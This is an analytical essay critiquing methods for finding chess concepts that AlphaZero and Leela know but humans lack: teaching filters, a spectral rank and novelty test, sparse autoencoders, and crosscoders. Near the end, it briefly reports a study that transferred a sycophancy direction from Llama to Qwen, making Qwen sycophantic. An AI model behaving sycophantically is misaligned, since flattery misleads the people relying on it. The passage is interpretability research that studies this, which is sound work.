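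Choosing test positions at random can also let training data leak into the test set. Two positions from the same game can be nearly identical, and if one is used for training and the other for testing, a student can score well on the second by remembering the first. Schut and colleagues say that testing on unseen prototypes rules out memorisation, but that is true only if the prototypes differ enough from one another.

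Schut and colleagues report that their filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts when they required a student whose overlap with the teacher was below 0.2. With so many candidates, a few will do well by luck, so the survivors' performance on the test positions used to select them probably overstates how teachable they are. Testing them on new prototypes would give a fairer estimate.

Passing the filter is still fairly good evidence that a vector has some use. Such a vector connects positions where the same lesson applies, and another player can learn that lesson from examples. Solving the optimisation problem alone is considerably weaker evidence.

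The filter does not test whether people already know a concept, because the student is an AlphaZero checkpoint, not a person. If this study counts training steps as McGrath and colleagues do, Kramnik's account of the early checkpoints implies that the student from step 16,000 still has much to learn about piece values and king safety, which any club player understands. A concept vector for "do not leave your king exposed" could easily pass the filter.

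The filter may favour familiar ideas, because a student this weak is more likely to learn a simple idea from a few examples than a subtle one that depends on a lot of chess knowledge. If AlphaZero had a concept that only a world-class player could understand, its early checkpoint might fail to learn it, and the researchers would discard the concept. This risk comes from using one filter both to remove noise and to choose concepts for grandmasters.

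A student trained on human games would be more informative. *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* examines networks that imitate players of different strengths. As the imitated skill rises, many familiar chess concepts become easier to read from the networks' activations. Researchers could teach AlphaZero's prototypes to the strongest of these networks. If it already chose AlphaZero's moves before the teaching, the concept would probably be familiar to strong players. If it did not, the concept would be a better candidate for novelty, although the network would share Maia-2's weaknesses as a stand-in for the best players.

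Schut and colleagues instead test for novelty separately, by comparing the surviving vectors with activations from human games. This removes another 27.1% of them, so only about 1.7% of the original candidates pass both filters.

### Sparse autoencoders on Leela Chess Zero

Solving a separate problem for each plan produces thousands of vectors with no obvious relation to one another. A sparse autoencoder takes a different approach and learns one large dictionary of directions for all positions. It is a small network that first turns the activations **h** into a list of feature strengths **f**, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild **h** by adding up the dictionary directions in those amounts. Training minimises

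‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ‖**f**‖₁

where **ĥ** is the rebuilt version. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few features. Like the method of Schut and colleagues, it needs no labels.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder looks at one position at a time, so it has no way to represent a plan. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, adapted it to the comparison between chosen and rejected rollouts and applied it to Leela. Each input joins the activations for the starting position to those for a later position, which comes from either a good or a bad rollout. The features form two groups. The *c*-features should describe what the two rollouts have in common and the *d*-features what separates them. An extra term in the loss encourages this split:

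‖**c**⁺ − **c**⁻‖₁ + ‖**d**⁺ ⊙ **d**⁻‖₁

The first part is zero when the two rollouts have the same *c*-features. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists number by number, so the second part is zero when no *d*-feature is active in both rollouts.

Poupart took positions from about 20,000 games in the archives of TCEC, a tournament for chess engines, and sampled rollouts from 200,000 of those positions for training. The dictionary had 2,048 features, of which about 73 were active at a time. It rebuilt Leela's activations with an *R*² of 0.81, so it failed to capture about a fifth of the variation.

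The *d*-features were supposed to separate good rollouts from bad ones, but they barely did. A linear probe using them had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.566, while guessing would score about 0.5. The probe scored 0.537 with the *c*-features and 0.578 with all the features together. Poupart writes that the probe did better with *c*-features than with *d*-features, but the reported scores show the reverse. Either way, the dictionary captured little of what made one plan better than another.

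The choice of rollouts may be part of the problem. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's full tree search to decide which line was best. Poupart scored moves directly from the network's outputs, without a search, and the best scoring rule played only about as well as choosing the policy's top move. The rollouts labelled good may therefore be fairly weak, and the features cannot reflect anything that only search would find.

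Some features were clearly artefacts. One was active mostly on the corner square a1, and another was active across almost the whole board in a single line of play and inactive elsewhere. The features Poupart could interpret, which the paper describes as cherry-picked, concerned protecting pieces and threats by rooks. Beginners' books cover both ideas, and the study did not compare the features with human games or human players, although Poupart presents the work as a discovery of new strategic concepts.

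Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, show why the quality of such a dictionary is hard to judge. They trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on a language model that had learned chess from the written moves of 16 million human games. To compare the autoencoders, they wrote functions that test for properties such as "there is a knight on f3" and "this piece is pinned". For each autoencoder, they found the feature that best matched each property and averaged the F1 scores.

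Karvonen and colleagues warn that the measure depends on the researchers' preconceptions. Like a linear probe, it cannot detect a concept that nobody has named.

The rules that Lin and colleagues wrote for features of Leela have a similar limit, and they also show that features and human concepts rarely match exactly. When a feature that they associate with checkmate threats by the opponent's queen was active, their rule held in 67% of cases, but the feature was active in only 10% of the cases that fitted the rule. Across six such tactical features, the rule held in 64.5% to 98.3% of the cases where the feature was active, and the feature was active in 7.7% to 75.2% of the cases that fitted the rule. Lin and colleagues attribute some of the low figures to feature splitting, in which several narrow features share what people treat as one concept. A narrow feature could also be a distinction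 that players do not make, and the rules cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

None of the Leela studies by Poupart, Lin and colleagues, or Sandmann and colleagues repeats the whole procedure of finding vectors, teaching them to a weaker network and comparing them with human games. Leela would suit the procedure well because it follows AlphaZero's method and has checkpoints of different strengths, which the late-training selection and the teaching experiment need. Poupart compared four of these checkpoints. AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, so Schut and colleagues could not release them, but they did publish the prototypes they showed to grandmasters. Anyone with a copy of Leela can check whether it prefers the same moves.

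## How does the spectral test compare engine games with human games?

The teaching experiment does not show whether grandmasters already know a concept, and Schut and colleagues say this is hard to settle by looking at the chess. A complex concept may resemble a familiar one, such as sacrificing material or playing against a long-term weakness, but apply to particular arrangements of pieces in a new way.

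The researchers wanted a measure that does not depend on anyone's judgement of the chess, so they used a two-part spectral test. They first counted the independent directions in the activations from AlphaZero's games and in those from the grandmasters' games, which helped them choose which layers to search. They then gave each concept vector a score showing which set of directions could rebuild it more accurately.

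### Span, rank and singular values

Suppose a layer has only three activations and researchers run four positions through it. They write the activations for each position as one row of a matrix:

| Position | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The span of these positions is the set of all activation patterns that can be made by multiplying each row by some number and adding the results. The pattern (5, 5, 6) is in the span because it equals five times row A plus twice row C. The pattern (1, 0, 0) is outside it because the first two activations are equal in every row, so they are equal in every pattern in the span.

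The rank is the number of independent directions in the span. Here it is 2, because the shared value of the first two activations and the value of the third are enough to specify any pattern in the span. Adding a position with activations (2, 2, 9) would leave the rank at 2, while adding one with (1, 0, 0) would raise it to 3, the maximum for three activations. If the first two activations were always equal in grandmaster games but differed in some of AlphaZero's games, then AlphaZero's games would contain a direction that the grandmaster games lack.

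Stacking the positions as columns would give the same count, because the rows and columns of any matrix span spaces of the same dimension. NYU's *Lecture Notes 2* (2017) use this fact to define the rank. The same fact means that the rank cannot exceed the smaller of the number of positions and the number of activations.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds a convenient set of directions for the span and puts them in order. It factors a matrix **Z** into three others:

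**Z** = **U** **Σ** **V**ᵀ

The matrix **Σ** contains the singular values, which measure how much each direction contributes, and ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places. For the four positions above, the decomposition has two parts:

| Singular value | Column of **V** (one number per activation) | Column of **U** (one number per position) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (0.14, 0.99, 0, 0) |
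| 5 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) |

Each column of **V** is a direction in the space of activations. The matching column of **U** gives each position's share of that direction. Multiplying the numbers together recovers the original matrix. For example, the first activation of position B is 10 × 0.99 × 0.71, or about 7.

The rank equals the number of singular values above zero. Rounding errors leave tiny values where there should be zeros, so software counts only values above a small cut-off.

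SVD orders the directions from the largest singular value to the smallest. The first *k* directions reconstruct the matrix with the smallest total squared error possible for any *k* directions. A direction therefore ranks high if it accounts for a lot of the activations, whether or not it matters for choosing good moves.

### The ranks of the two sets of games

Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmaster games. They ran all of them through AlphaZero's network and, for each layer they examined, stacked the activations into two matrices, one for AlphaZero's games and one for the human games, with one row per position. The human matrix therefore shows how AlphaZero represents positions that grandmasters reached, and it contains no direct information about how grandmasters think about them.

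The sample size matters because the rank cannot exceed the number of rows. The largest layers have 16,384 activations, so a sample of 10,000 positions would have capped their rank at 10,000. With 17,184 positions, the maximum depends only on the size of the layer.

| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
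| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

In layer 19, positions from AlphaZero's games span 412 more independent directions than positions from human games, a difference of about 5%. In layer 23, they span 227 more, or about 3.5%. AlphaZero's rank could not be larger if its span lay entirely within the human span, so its positions must contain at least 412 independent directions in layer 19 that no combination of the human positions can produce.

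Schut and colleagues informally describe the rank as "a proxy for the number of concepts". Beside the table, they say the difference suggests that AlphaZero's games may contain concepts missing from human games. In their conclusion, they make the stronger claim that the spectral analysis shows that AlphaZero's games encode features that human games do not. The ranks support this claim for the positions they sampled if a "feature" is just a direction, but a direction need not be a chess idea.

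The researchers looked only at the input and at layers near the end of the network, where concepts tend to be more complex and more likely to affect the choice of move. Layers 19 and 23 had the largest gaps, so they searched those layers for new concepts.

Layer 20, in the value branch, has only 64 activations, and the engine games and the human games each span all 64 dimensions. Any vector in that layer lies in both spans, so comparing ranks cannot distinguish the two sets. In layer 21, the ranks differ by only two.

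### Why the input ranks matter

AlphaZero's games may have a higher rank than human games in layer 19 only because their positions are more varied. AlphaZero's games are longer, and greater variety, if present, could raise the rank at the input and then in every later layer. The gap in layer 19 would then not be evidence about concepts.

Schut and colleagues included the input ranks to check for this. Human games have a slightly higher input rank than engine games, 730 against 728, but a lower rank in layers 19 and 23. In a footnote to their 2023 preprint, they conclude that the difference "is not due to variance". In the published paper, they more cautiously assume that other factors are responsible.

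Both input ranks are less than a tenth of the maximum of 7,616. McGrath and colleagues describe the input as a stack of 119 grids, each with one number for every square of the board, covering the current position and the seven before it. For each of the eight positions, 12 grids mark where each side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns stand. The other grids record repetitions, castling rights, the side to move and two move counters, and each has the same value on every square.

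The 12 piece grids for one board have 768 entries, but 32 are always zero because pawns never stand on the first or last row. That leaves 736, and the remaining grids can add only a few more directions. Both input ranks are therefore about as high as a single board allows, although eight different boards could in principle supply several thousand directions. Perhaps the researchers entered the positions without their histories. Either way, both ranks are so close to a ceiling that they have little room to differ, so the check would probably miss a modest difference in variety.

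The rank also rises more than tenfold between the input and layer 19. It can rise because the network replaces negative numbers with zero after each step; weighted sums alone never create new independent directions. Suppose three positions have the single input values 1, 2 and 3, which gives a rank of 1. If a layer computes two activations, the input itself and the input minus 2 with negative results replaced by zero, the positions become (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 1), and the rank is 2.

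McGrath and colleagues note that even an untrained network represents positions in many more dimensions than the input does. The evidence is therefore the difference in rank between the engine games and the human games, not a high rank in a late layer by itself.

### A novelty score for each concept

The ranks show the sizes of the two spans but not how much they overlap. In the small example above, a second set of positions consisting of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) would also have rank 2 but a different span. In layer 19, the two ranks add up to 16,126, less than the layer's 16,384 dimensions, so the spans could have these ranks without sharing a single direction, although two collections of chess games surely have a great deal in common. The ranks also cannot show whether a particular concept vector is closer to one set of games or the other.

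For that, Schut and colleagues apply SVD to both matrices. Let **h**₁, **h**₂ and so on be the directions from the human games, in order of importance, and let **a**₁, **a**₂ and so on be the directions from AlphaZero's games. The novelty score of a concept vector **v**, using *k* directions from each set, is:

score(*k*) = min ‖**v** − (β₁**h**₁ + … + βₖ**h**ₖ)‖² − min ‖**v** − (γ₁**a**₁ + … + γₖ**a**ₖ)‖²

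The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared numbers in the vector. Linear regression finds the weights β and γ that make each part as small as possible. The first part is then the error left after rebuilding the concept from human directions, and the second is the error left after rebuilding it from AlphaZero's directions. A positive score means that AlphaZero's directions rebuild the concept better.

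The calculation is simpler than it looks, because SVD directions all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The best weight for a direction is just the concept's score along it, **v** · **h**₁ for example, and using that direction reduces the error by the square of this number. The novelty score is therefore:

score(*k*) = [(**v** · **a**₁)² + … + (**v** · **a**ₖ)²] − [(**v** · **h**₁)² + … + (**v** · **h**ₖ)²]

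The score measures how much more of the concept lies along AlphaZero's first *k* directions than along the first *k* human ones. Doubling the length of **v** multiplies the score by four but does not change its sign.

### Why the researchers try many values of *k*

Schut and colleagues avoid using every direction in each span because the ranks differ, which would give the set with more directions an advantage. In layer 19, AlphaZero's span covers 8,269 of the 16,384 dimensions and the human span covers 7,857. A random vector of length 1 would on average have 50.5% of its squared length inside AlphaZero's span and 48.0% inside the human span, so it would receive a novelty score of about +0.025 despite having nothing to do with chess.

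With the same *k* on both sides, a random vector scores zero on average. A real concept's score may depend on *k*, so the researchers calculate it for various values. They accept a concept only if the error with AlphaZero's directions is smaller than the error with human directions at every *k*.

If *k* reached the number of activations in the layer, both sets of directions would rebuild any vector perfectly, and no concept could pass. In layer 19, the human games yield only 7,857 directions, so a fair comparison can't use a larger *k* than that.

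### The directions are columns of V

Both versions of the paper by Schut and colleagues put one position in each row of the matrix and take the directions in the novelty score from the columns of **U**. They state that these columns form a basis (a minimal set of directions that generates the span) for the rows of the matrix. But according to Davenport's (2021) Georgia Tech course notes, the columns of **U** are a basis for the columns of a matrix, and the columns of **V** are a basis for its rows. With positions as rows, the directions in activation space are therefore the columns of **V**.

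In the small example, a column of **U** has four numbers, one for each position, while a concept vector in that layer would have three, one for each activation. In layer 19, a column of **U** would have 17,184 numbers and a concept vector has 16,384. Vectors of different lengths can't be subtracted from each other, so the score can't be calculated exactly as the papers print it.

This is most likely a slip in the notation. McGrath and colleagues, whose study involved all five of Schut's co-authors, stack positions as columns. That swaps the roles of **U** and **V** and would make the printed formula correct. Software would also normally stop with an error if two vectors had different lengths, so the researchers probably used the right directions. Anyone repeating the test on another engine with positions as rows would need to take the directions from **V**. The slip does not affect the rank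 table, because the rank is the same either way.

### How a concept can fail the test

Suppose a layer has three activations, and SVD gives these directions:

- From human games: (1, 0, 0), then (0, 1, 0).
- From AlphaZero's games: (0.8, 0.6, 0), then (0, 0, 1).

The human positions vary only in the first two activations, while those from AlphaZero's games also vary in the third. The concept to test is the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1.

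At *k* = 1, the concept's dot product with the first human direction is 0.6, so that direction accounts for 0.6² = 0.36 of the concept's squared length and leaves an error of 0.64. The concept's dot product with AlphaZero's first direction is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, which leaves an error of 1 − 0.96² ≈ 0.08. The novelty score is 0.64 − 0.08 = +0.56, so the concept looks strongly associated with AlphaZero's games.

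At *k* = 2, the second human direction accounts for the remaining 0.64, and the human error falls to zero. AlphaZero's second direction does not help, because the concept does not use the third activation. AlphaZero's error therefore stays at about 0.08, and the novelty score is −0.08. The researchers would reject this concept.

Rejecting the concept is correct because it lies entirely within the human span. A test that used only the most important direction would have accepted it with a high score.

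The table adds two other concepts, also of length 1, and scores them against the same directions.

| Concept | Score at *k* = 1 | Score at *k* = 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | +0.56 | −0.08 | Rejected |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.13 | +0.51 | Rejected |
| (0.48, 0.36, 0.8) | +0.13 | +0.64 | Accepted |

The concept (0.6, 0, 0.8) fails for a less convincing reason. Almost two thirds of its squared length comes from the third activation, which never varies in the human games, so most of the concept is outside the human span. But its first component matches the leading human direction better than it matches AlphaZero's, and one negative score is enough for rejection. The rule can therefore reject a concept that contains something missing from human games.

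The concept (0.48, 0.36, 0.8) passes because it is a combination of AlphaZero's two directions, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. AlphaZero's directions reconstruct it exactly at *k* = 2, while the human directions leave an error of 0.64.

### What passed both filters

Schut and colleagues plot the novelty scores of 120 concepts from layer 19 at different values of *k* and show which ones they accepted. The 27.1% that the novelty test removed cannot be a share of these 120 alone, since removing 32 would be 26.7% and removing 33 would be 27.5%. That percentage may also include concepts from layer 23.

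The paper reports the results of both filters as percentages, without the number of concepts. The novelty test removed 27.1% of the concepts that reached it. At least 48 concepts must have reached it, because 48 is the smallest total for which removing a whole number of concepts, in this case 13, gives 27.1%.

The teaching experiment, which does not involve human games, accounts for nearly all the reduction in candidate vectors. It removes 976 of every 1,000. The novelty test, which compares engine games with human games, then removes six or seven of the remaining 24, leaving 17 or 18.

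The researchers ran the novelty test only on concepts that had passed an earlier test, so its results do not show how many of the 976 discarded vectors would have passed it. About 73% of the concepts tested for novelty passed, although each needed a positive score at every *k*. This high pass rate is not surprising, because the researchers fitted the vectors to positions from AlphaZero's own games. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how often a familiar concept, such as an open file, would pass the same test.

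## What do a higher rank and a positive novelty score fail to show?

Schut and colleagues treat a higher rank and a positive novelty score as signs of knowledge that human games lack. In the paper, they answer two possible objections, about sample size and game length, and accept that their method covers only linear concepts. They do not answer the other objections to the spectral test, which come from working through their formulas and their description of the data.

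### The overlap between the two spans

In layer 19, the published ranks are 8,269 for AlphaZero and 7,857 for human games, so at least 412 of AlphaZero's directions lie outside the human span. The true number could be much larger, and some human directions may lie outside AlphaZero's span, because the ranks do not determine how many directions the two spans share. The table shows four possibilities that fit both ranks.

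| Directions in both spans | Only in AlphaZero's games | Only in human games | Rank of both sets together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,857 | 412 | 0 | 8,269 |
| 7,500 | 769 | 357 | 8,626 |
| 6,000 | 2,269 | 1,857 | 10,126 |
| 0 | 8,269 | 7,857 | 16,126 |

In every row, AlphaZero's games have directions that human games lack, so the claim about missing features holds. But the reverse is also true in every row except the first. Any two large collections of games would probably differ in this way, even if the players knew the same things.

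A direction can be missing from a set of games without a concept being missing. At the input layer, human games have a rank of 730 and AlphaZero's have 728, so the human positions contain at least two directions that AlphaZero's positions lack. A knight on a square that no knight occupies in AlphaZero's sample would be enough to add a direction, but it would not be a human-only idea.

A program that played random legal moves would reach positions that no strong player allows, with kings in the middle of the board and queens left to be captured. Its games might well have a higher rank than AlphaZero's, although the program would have no chess concepts. The rank measures how much the network's responses vary across a set of positions, and that variety can come from things other than good ideas.

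### How firm is the gap of 412?

Schut and colleagues do not say in the paper what cut-off they used when counting singular values towards the rank. The default cut-off in NumPy, a widely used Python library, is the largest singular value multiplied by the longer side of the matrix and by the computer's rounding precision. For 17,184 positions, this is about 0.2% of the largest singular value in single precision and about half a billion times smaller in double precision. If many of AlphaZero's extra directions are weak, the gap in rank could change a lot between the two precisions.

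A cut-off of this kind can also treat the two sets of games differently. Suppose each set has a weak direction with a singular value of 0.022, and the largest singular value is 10 in the first set and 12 in the second. A cut-off at 0.2% of the largest value is then 0.020 for the first set and 0.024 for the second, so the weak direction adds to only the first set's rank, although it is equally strong in both.

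The largest singular value may depend mostly on the average position. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how varied language models' answers are, reports that the average direction dominates the results unless researchers subtract it first, though the study's main comparisons came out the same with or without the subtraction. Schut and colleagues do not describe subtracting the average.

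The sample of 17,184 positions did not cap the rank, but more positions could still raise it. Both ranks in layer 19 are less than half the number of positions, so the samples probably cover the common patterns well, but rare patterns are harder to cover. A pattern that occurs in 1 of every 20,000 positions has a 58% chance of appearing in a random sample of 17,184, so almost half the time it would appear in only one of two such samples from the same games.

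These disagreements would mostly cancel out if rare patterns turned up independently, but less so if one strange game supplied several related patterns at once. A gap of 412 may be far too large to be chance, but the researchers do not report comparing two samples of grandmaster games with each other, or two samples of AlphaZero's games. Without that comparison, we don't know how large a gap to expect when there is no real difference.

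The rank also gives every direction the same weight, however little it contributes. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, gives the example of a model with a rank of 10 in which two dimensions account for 95% of the variance. The tutorial describes its effective dimensionality as close to two. Two common measures put a number on this. Both use the share *p* of the total variance that each direction accounts for:

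participation ratio = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

effective rank = exp(−*p*₁ log *p*₁ − *p*₂ log *p*₂ − …)

If the two leading directions in the tutorial's example split the 95% equally and the other eight split the remaining 5% equally, the participation ratio is 2.2 and the effective rank is 2.6. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) credits effective rank to Roy and Vetterli and shows that the participation ratio can never exceed it. The two measures are equal when some directions have equal shares and the rest have none.

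These measures change gradually. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) calls the participation ratio "softer" than the rank because it falls slightly when one of several equal directions weakens, whereas the rank stays the same until that direction disappears. The paper also distinguishes the true value from the value researchers calculate from a sample, so these measures would need repeated samples too.

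If AlphaZero's extra directions are all weak, the effective rank of its games could be equal to or lower than that of the human games. That would show that the gap of 412 consists of the directions that depend most on the cut-off and the sample. It would not refute Schut and colleagues, because a new idea that comes up in one game out of fifty would also account for very little variance.

### A familiar direction can get a high novelty score

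A concept can get a high novelty score just because its main direction comes early in AlphaZero's list and late in the human one.

Suppose a layer has three activations, *x*, *y* and *z*, and the SVD directions are the three axes. In human games the order of importance is *x*, *y*, *z*, and in AlphaZero's games it is *z*, *y*, *x*. The concept to test is (0, 0.1, 0.995), which has a length of 1 after rounding.

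| *k* | Human directions | Error | AlphaZero directions | Error | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* | 1.00 | *z* | 0.01 | +0.99 |
| 2 | *x*, *y* | 0.99 | *z*, *y* | 0.00 | +0.99 |
| 3 | *x*, *y*, *z* | 0.00 | *z*, *y*, *x* | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The concept passes at *k* = 1 and *k* = 2 with almost the highest possible score. Yet it lies entirely inside the human span, because the human games vary in all three activations. In this imaginary case, the direction *z* might stand for pulling an active queen back to regroup, which grandmasters do occasionally and AlphaZero does often. The score would then show that AlphaZero uses the idea more, not that grandmasters lack it.

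Schut and colleagues make a stronger claim for the score. They say that their framework selects only concepts with information unique to AlphaZero's games, and that the novelty score shows that the concept behind Qc1 is "likely" known only to machines.

Whether the filter supports that claim depends on which values of *k* the researchers tried. Once *k* reaches the rank of the human games, which is 7,857 in layer 19, the human directions perfectly reconstruct any concept inside the human span, so such a concept cannot have a positive score. If the researchers went as far as *k* = 7,857, every concept they accepted from layer 19 lies at least partly outside the human span. If they stopped earlier, some accepted concepts could be like the one in the table. The text of the paper says only that they used "various values for *k*".

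A more direct measure of absence is the part of the concept that no combination of the human directions can reconstruct. For (0, 0.1, 0.995), that part is zero. This measure also needs a baseline, because a random vector in layer 19 would on average have 52% of its squared length outside the span of the human directions. A discovered concept would have to stand out on this measure from both random vectors and familiar concepts.

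Finding a concept outside the human span would also show only that it is absent from one sample of positions. The sample has 17,184 positions, about as many as 215 games of 40 moves contain. Drawing the positions from many more games makes the sample more varied, but it is still a tiny part of recorded grandmaster chess.

### The vectors come from AlphaZero's own games

Schut and colleagues fit their concept vectors to positions from AlphaZero's games, so those games probably have an advantage in the novelty test whether or not the concept is new.

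This happens because the solver looks for the smallest vector that separates AlphaZero's chosen line from the rejected lines. To produce a gap of 1, an activation that differs by 2 between the lines needs a weight of ½, while one that differs by 4 needs only ¼. The solver therefore favours activations that vary strongly in AlphaZero's rollouts. These activations are also likely to vary strongly across AlphaZero's games, and so to contribute heavily to the leading directions for those games.

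The mathematics does not guarantee the advantage. Minimising the sum of the squared weights would have made each vector a combination of the activations in its rollouts, because any other component would add to the sum without helping to meet the constraints. The researchers instead minimised the sum of absolute values, which allows other solutions. For example, given the differences (2, 1, −1) and (4, −1, 0), the solver returns (½, 0, 0), which is not a combination of the two. So the vectors probably lean towards AlphaZero's directions, but nobody has measured by how much.

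Some of the vectors may also be near-copies of one another. In their 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues dropped 580 of 1,371 concepts from a later analysis because they correlated above 0.99 with others. The 1,371 included both labelled and discovered concepts. If many of the concepts in the novelty test were near-copies, the 73% pass rate would reflect fewer distinct ideas than it seems to.

Finding a concept without labels does not make it new either. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are especially useful for discovering "unknown" concepts, meaning ones the researcher could not have specified beforehand. They point out that such a concept may be well understood once it is found. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks on a headline. The concepts from AlphaZero are certainly unknown in this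 sense.

### One network reads both sets of games

AlphaZero's network produces the activations for both sets of games, but it learned only from its own. It may therefore distinguish more finely between positions from its own games than between positions that only people tend to reach, and this alone could give AlphaZero's games a higher rank. Schut and colleagues recognise the general problem in their teaching experiment, where they took random comparison positions from AlphaZero's games instead of human ones partly because those positions are closer to the network's training data. The rank comparison cannot avoid the problem this way because one of its two sets has to be human. The opposite effect is also possible, since unfamiliar positions may produce unusual activations and raise the human rank.

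The test also compares games, not what the players know. Schut and colleagues observed that when the grandmasters in the preprint solved puzzles after their training, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. A database of games would have recorded only the chosen move.

People and AlphaZero also play under different incentives. Schut and colleagues note that a grandmaster with an advantage will often simplify the position to win quickly and with little risk, because time and energy are limited. AlphaZero's training does not penalize slow wins, so it sometimes chooses a long strategic plan. When grandmasters understand such a plan but avoid it to win quickly and safely, AlphaZero's games contain positions that the human games lack.

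The two sets of games also differ in their openings. On given hardware, the trained AlphaZero always plays the same move in the same position, so the researchers had to start the 1,308 games used for their concept vectors from different openings. Grandmasters choose their own openings and often return to popular ones, and a repeated position adds nothing to the rank. If the rank comparison used the same simulated games, AlphaZero's set may have had more varied openings by design. McGrath and colleagues removed duplicate positions, but Schut and colleagues do not mention doing so. AlphaZero's games are also longer, and the input ranks are too close to their ceiling to rule out an effect.

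### False unique features in language models

Some researchers who compare language models have tested their tools on a similar problem. One tool is the crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but learns a single dictionary of features for two models. Each feature has one strength for a given piece of text and a separate direction in each model's activations. If a feature's direction in one model shrinks to zero, researchers classify the feature as unique to the other model.

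Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, checked this classification on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They compared its base version with a version that Google had trained further for conversation. A standard crosscoder classified 3,176 features as unique to the chat version, but most of them turned out not to be specific to it. They traced the errors to the penalty that keeps the dictionary sparse, which for each feature is

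*f* × (‖**d**_base‖ + ‖**d**_chat‖)

where *f* is the feature's strength and the **d**'s are its two directions.

The penalty can shrink a weak direction to zero. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1, and an accurate reconstruction needs a direction of length 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. If the penalty is 0.4 per unit of length and the error is squared, the lengths that minimize the total loss are 0.8 and 0. The crosscoder then represents the concept as absent from the base model, even though the base model has it at a tenth of the chat model's strength.

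The penalty can also split a shared concept in two. One shared feature with a direction of length 1 in each model adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two separate features, each with a direction of length 1 in only one of the models, also add 2 in total. Training can therefore settle on either solution, and in the second case a concept that both models have looks like two concepts, each unique to one model.

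Minder and colleagues detect these errors with Latent Scaling. They take a feature that is supposedly unique to the chat model and find the scaling factor β that makes it best fit the base model's activations. They do the same for the chat model's activations and divide the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models.

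They also trained a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and has no penalty on length. Most of the features it classified as unique to the chat model passed the check. To test whether those features affect predictions, they added the features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. The half that the crosscoder rated most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions for the first nine words or word fragments of an answer, while the other half closed only 6%.

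The novelty score has no such penalty, so it cannot go wrong in this way. But a concept that is only weaker in one set of games can still look absent from it, as (0, 0.1, 0.995) does for small values of *k*. Minder and colleagues also could not distinguish features that were new to the chat model from existing ones that had started to respond to different text. The equivalent problem in chess would be telling a new idea from an old one that AlphaZero uses in unusual positions.

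In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) tested their tools on artificial data where they knew the right answer. They simulated two models with 2,048 concepts between them, 102 of which existed in only one model. A new type of crosscoder, which reserves part of its dictionary for each model, found more of these unique concepts than the standard type, but it generally gave more false positives, some of which were shared concepts. They consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than flagging too many. When the claim is that a chess concept is new to people, however, a false positive is the worse mistake.

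The same study shows that a direction can be a mixture of features in a dictionary even when it closely matches none of them. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared a direction for sycophancy in Llama, a language model from Meta, with all 131,072 features in their dictionary. The closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.38, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet a weighted average of shared features approximated the direction well enough to transfer it to Qwen, a model from Alibaba, which then became sycophantic in a strikingly similar way.

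Comparing two networks directly may not cleanly separate shared features from unique ones either. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a conventional language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each input. The features fell along a continuous range, without the clear shared and unique groups that researchers usually find when they compare a model with a further-trained version of itself. The number of unique features then depends on where researchers put the threshold. The same might be true of AlphaZero and a network that learned from human games.

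### New combinations of old ideas

The rank comparison can miss new combinations of familiar ideas, as well as concepts that the network stores in a nonlinear form. Suppose one activation is 1 when a player gives up material, and another is 1 when the player leaves the king in the centre. Human games contain positions with the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), but never (1, 1), because no human does both at once. AlphaZero's games contain all three, but both sets of activations have rank 2.

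The rank is 2 for both sets, since (1, 1) is the sum of the other two, so the spectral test does not detect the combination that appears in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. The test could detect it only if some other activation responded to the two ideas occurring together, which may happen often in a deep network but does not have to. Schut and colleagues say that their discovered concepts often combine familiar ones in unusual ways, so the test may miss some of the concepts they want to find.

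### Controls that would answer these objections

Each of these objections has a fairly simple control, apart from the gap between what players know and what they play.

| Objection | Control | Result that would support novelty |
|---|---|---|
| The overlap is unknown | Calculate the rank of both sets of games together | The combined rank is close to AlphaZero's alone |
| The rank depends on the cut-off and the sample | Use several cut-offs and two separate samples from each source | The gap between sources is much larger than the gap within either source |
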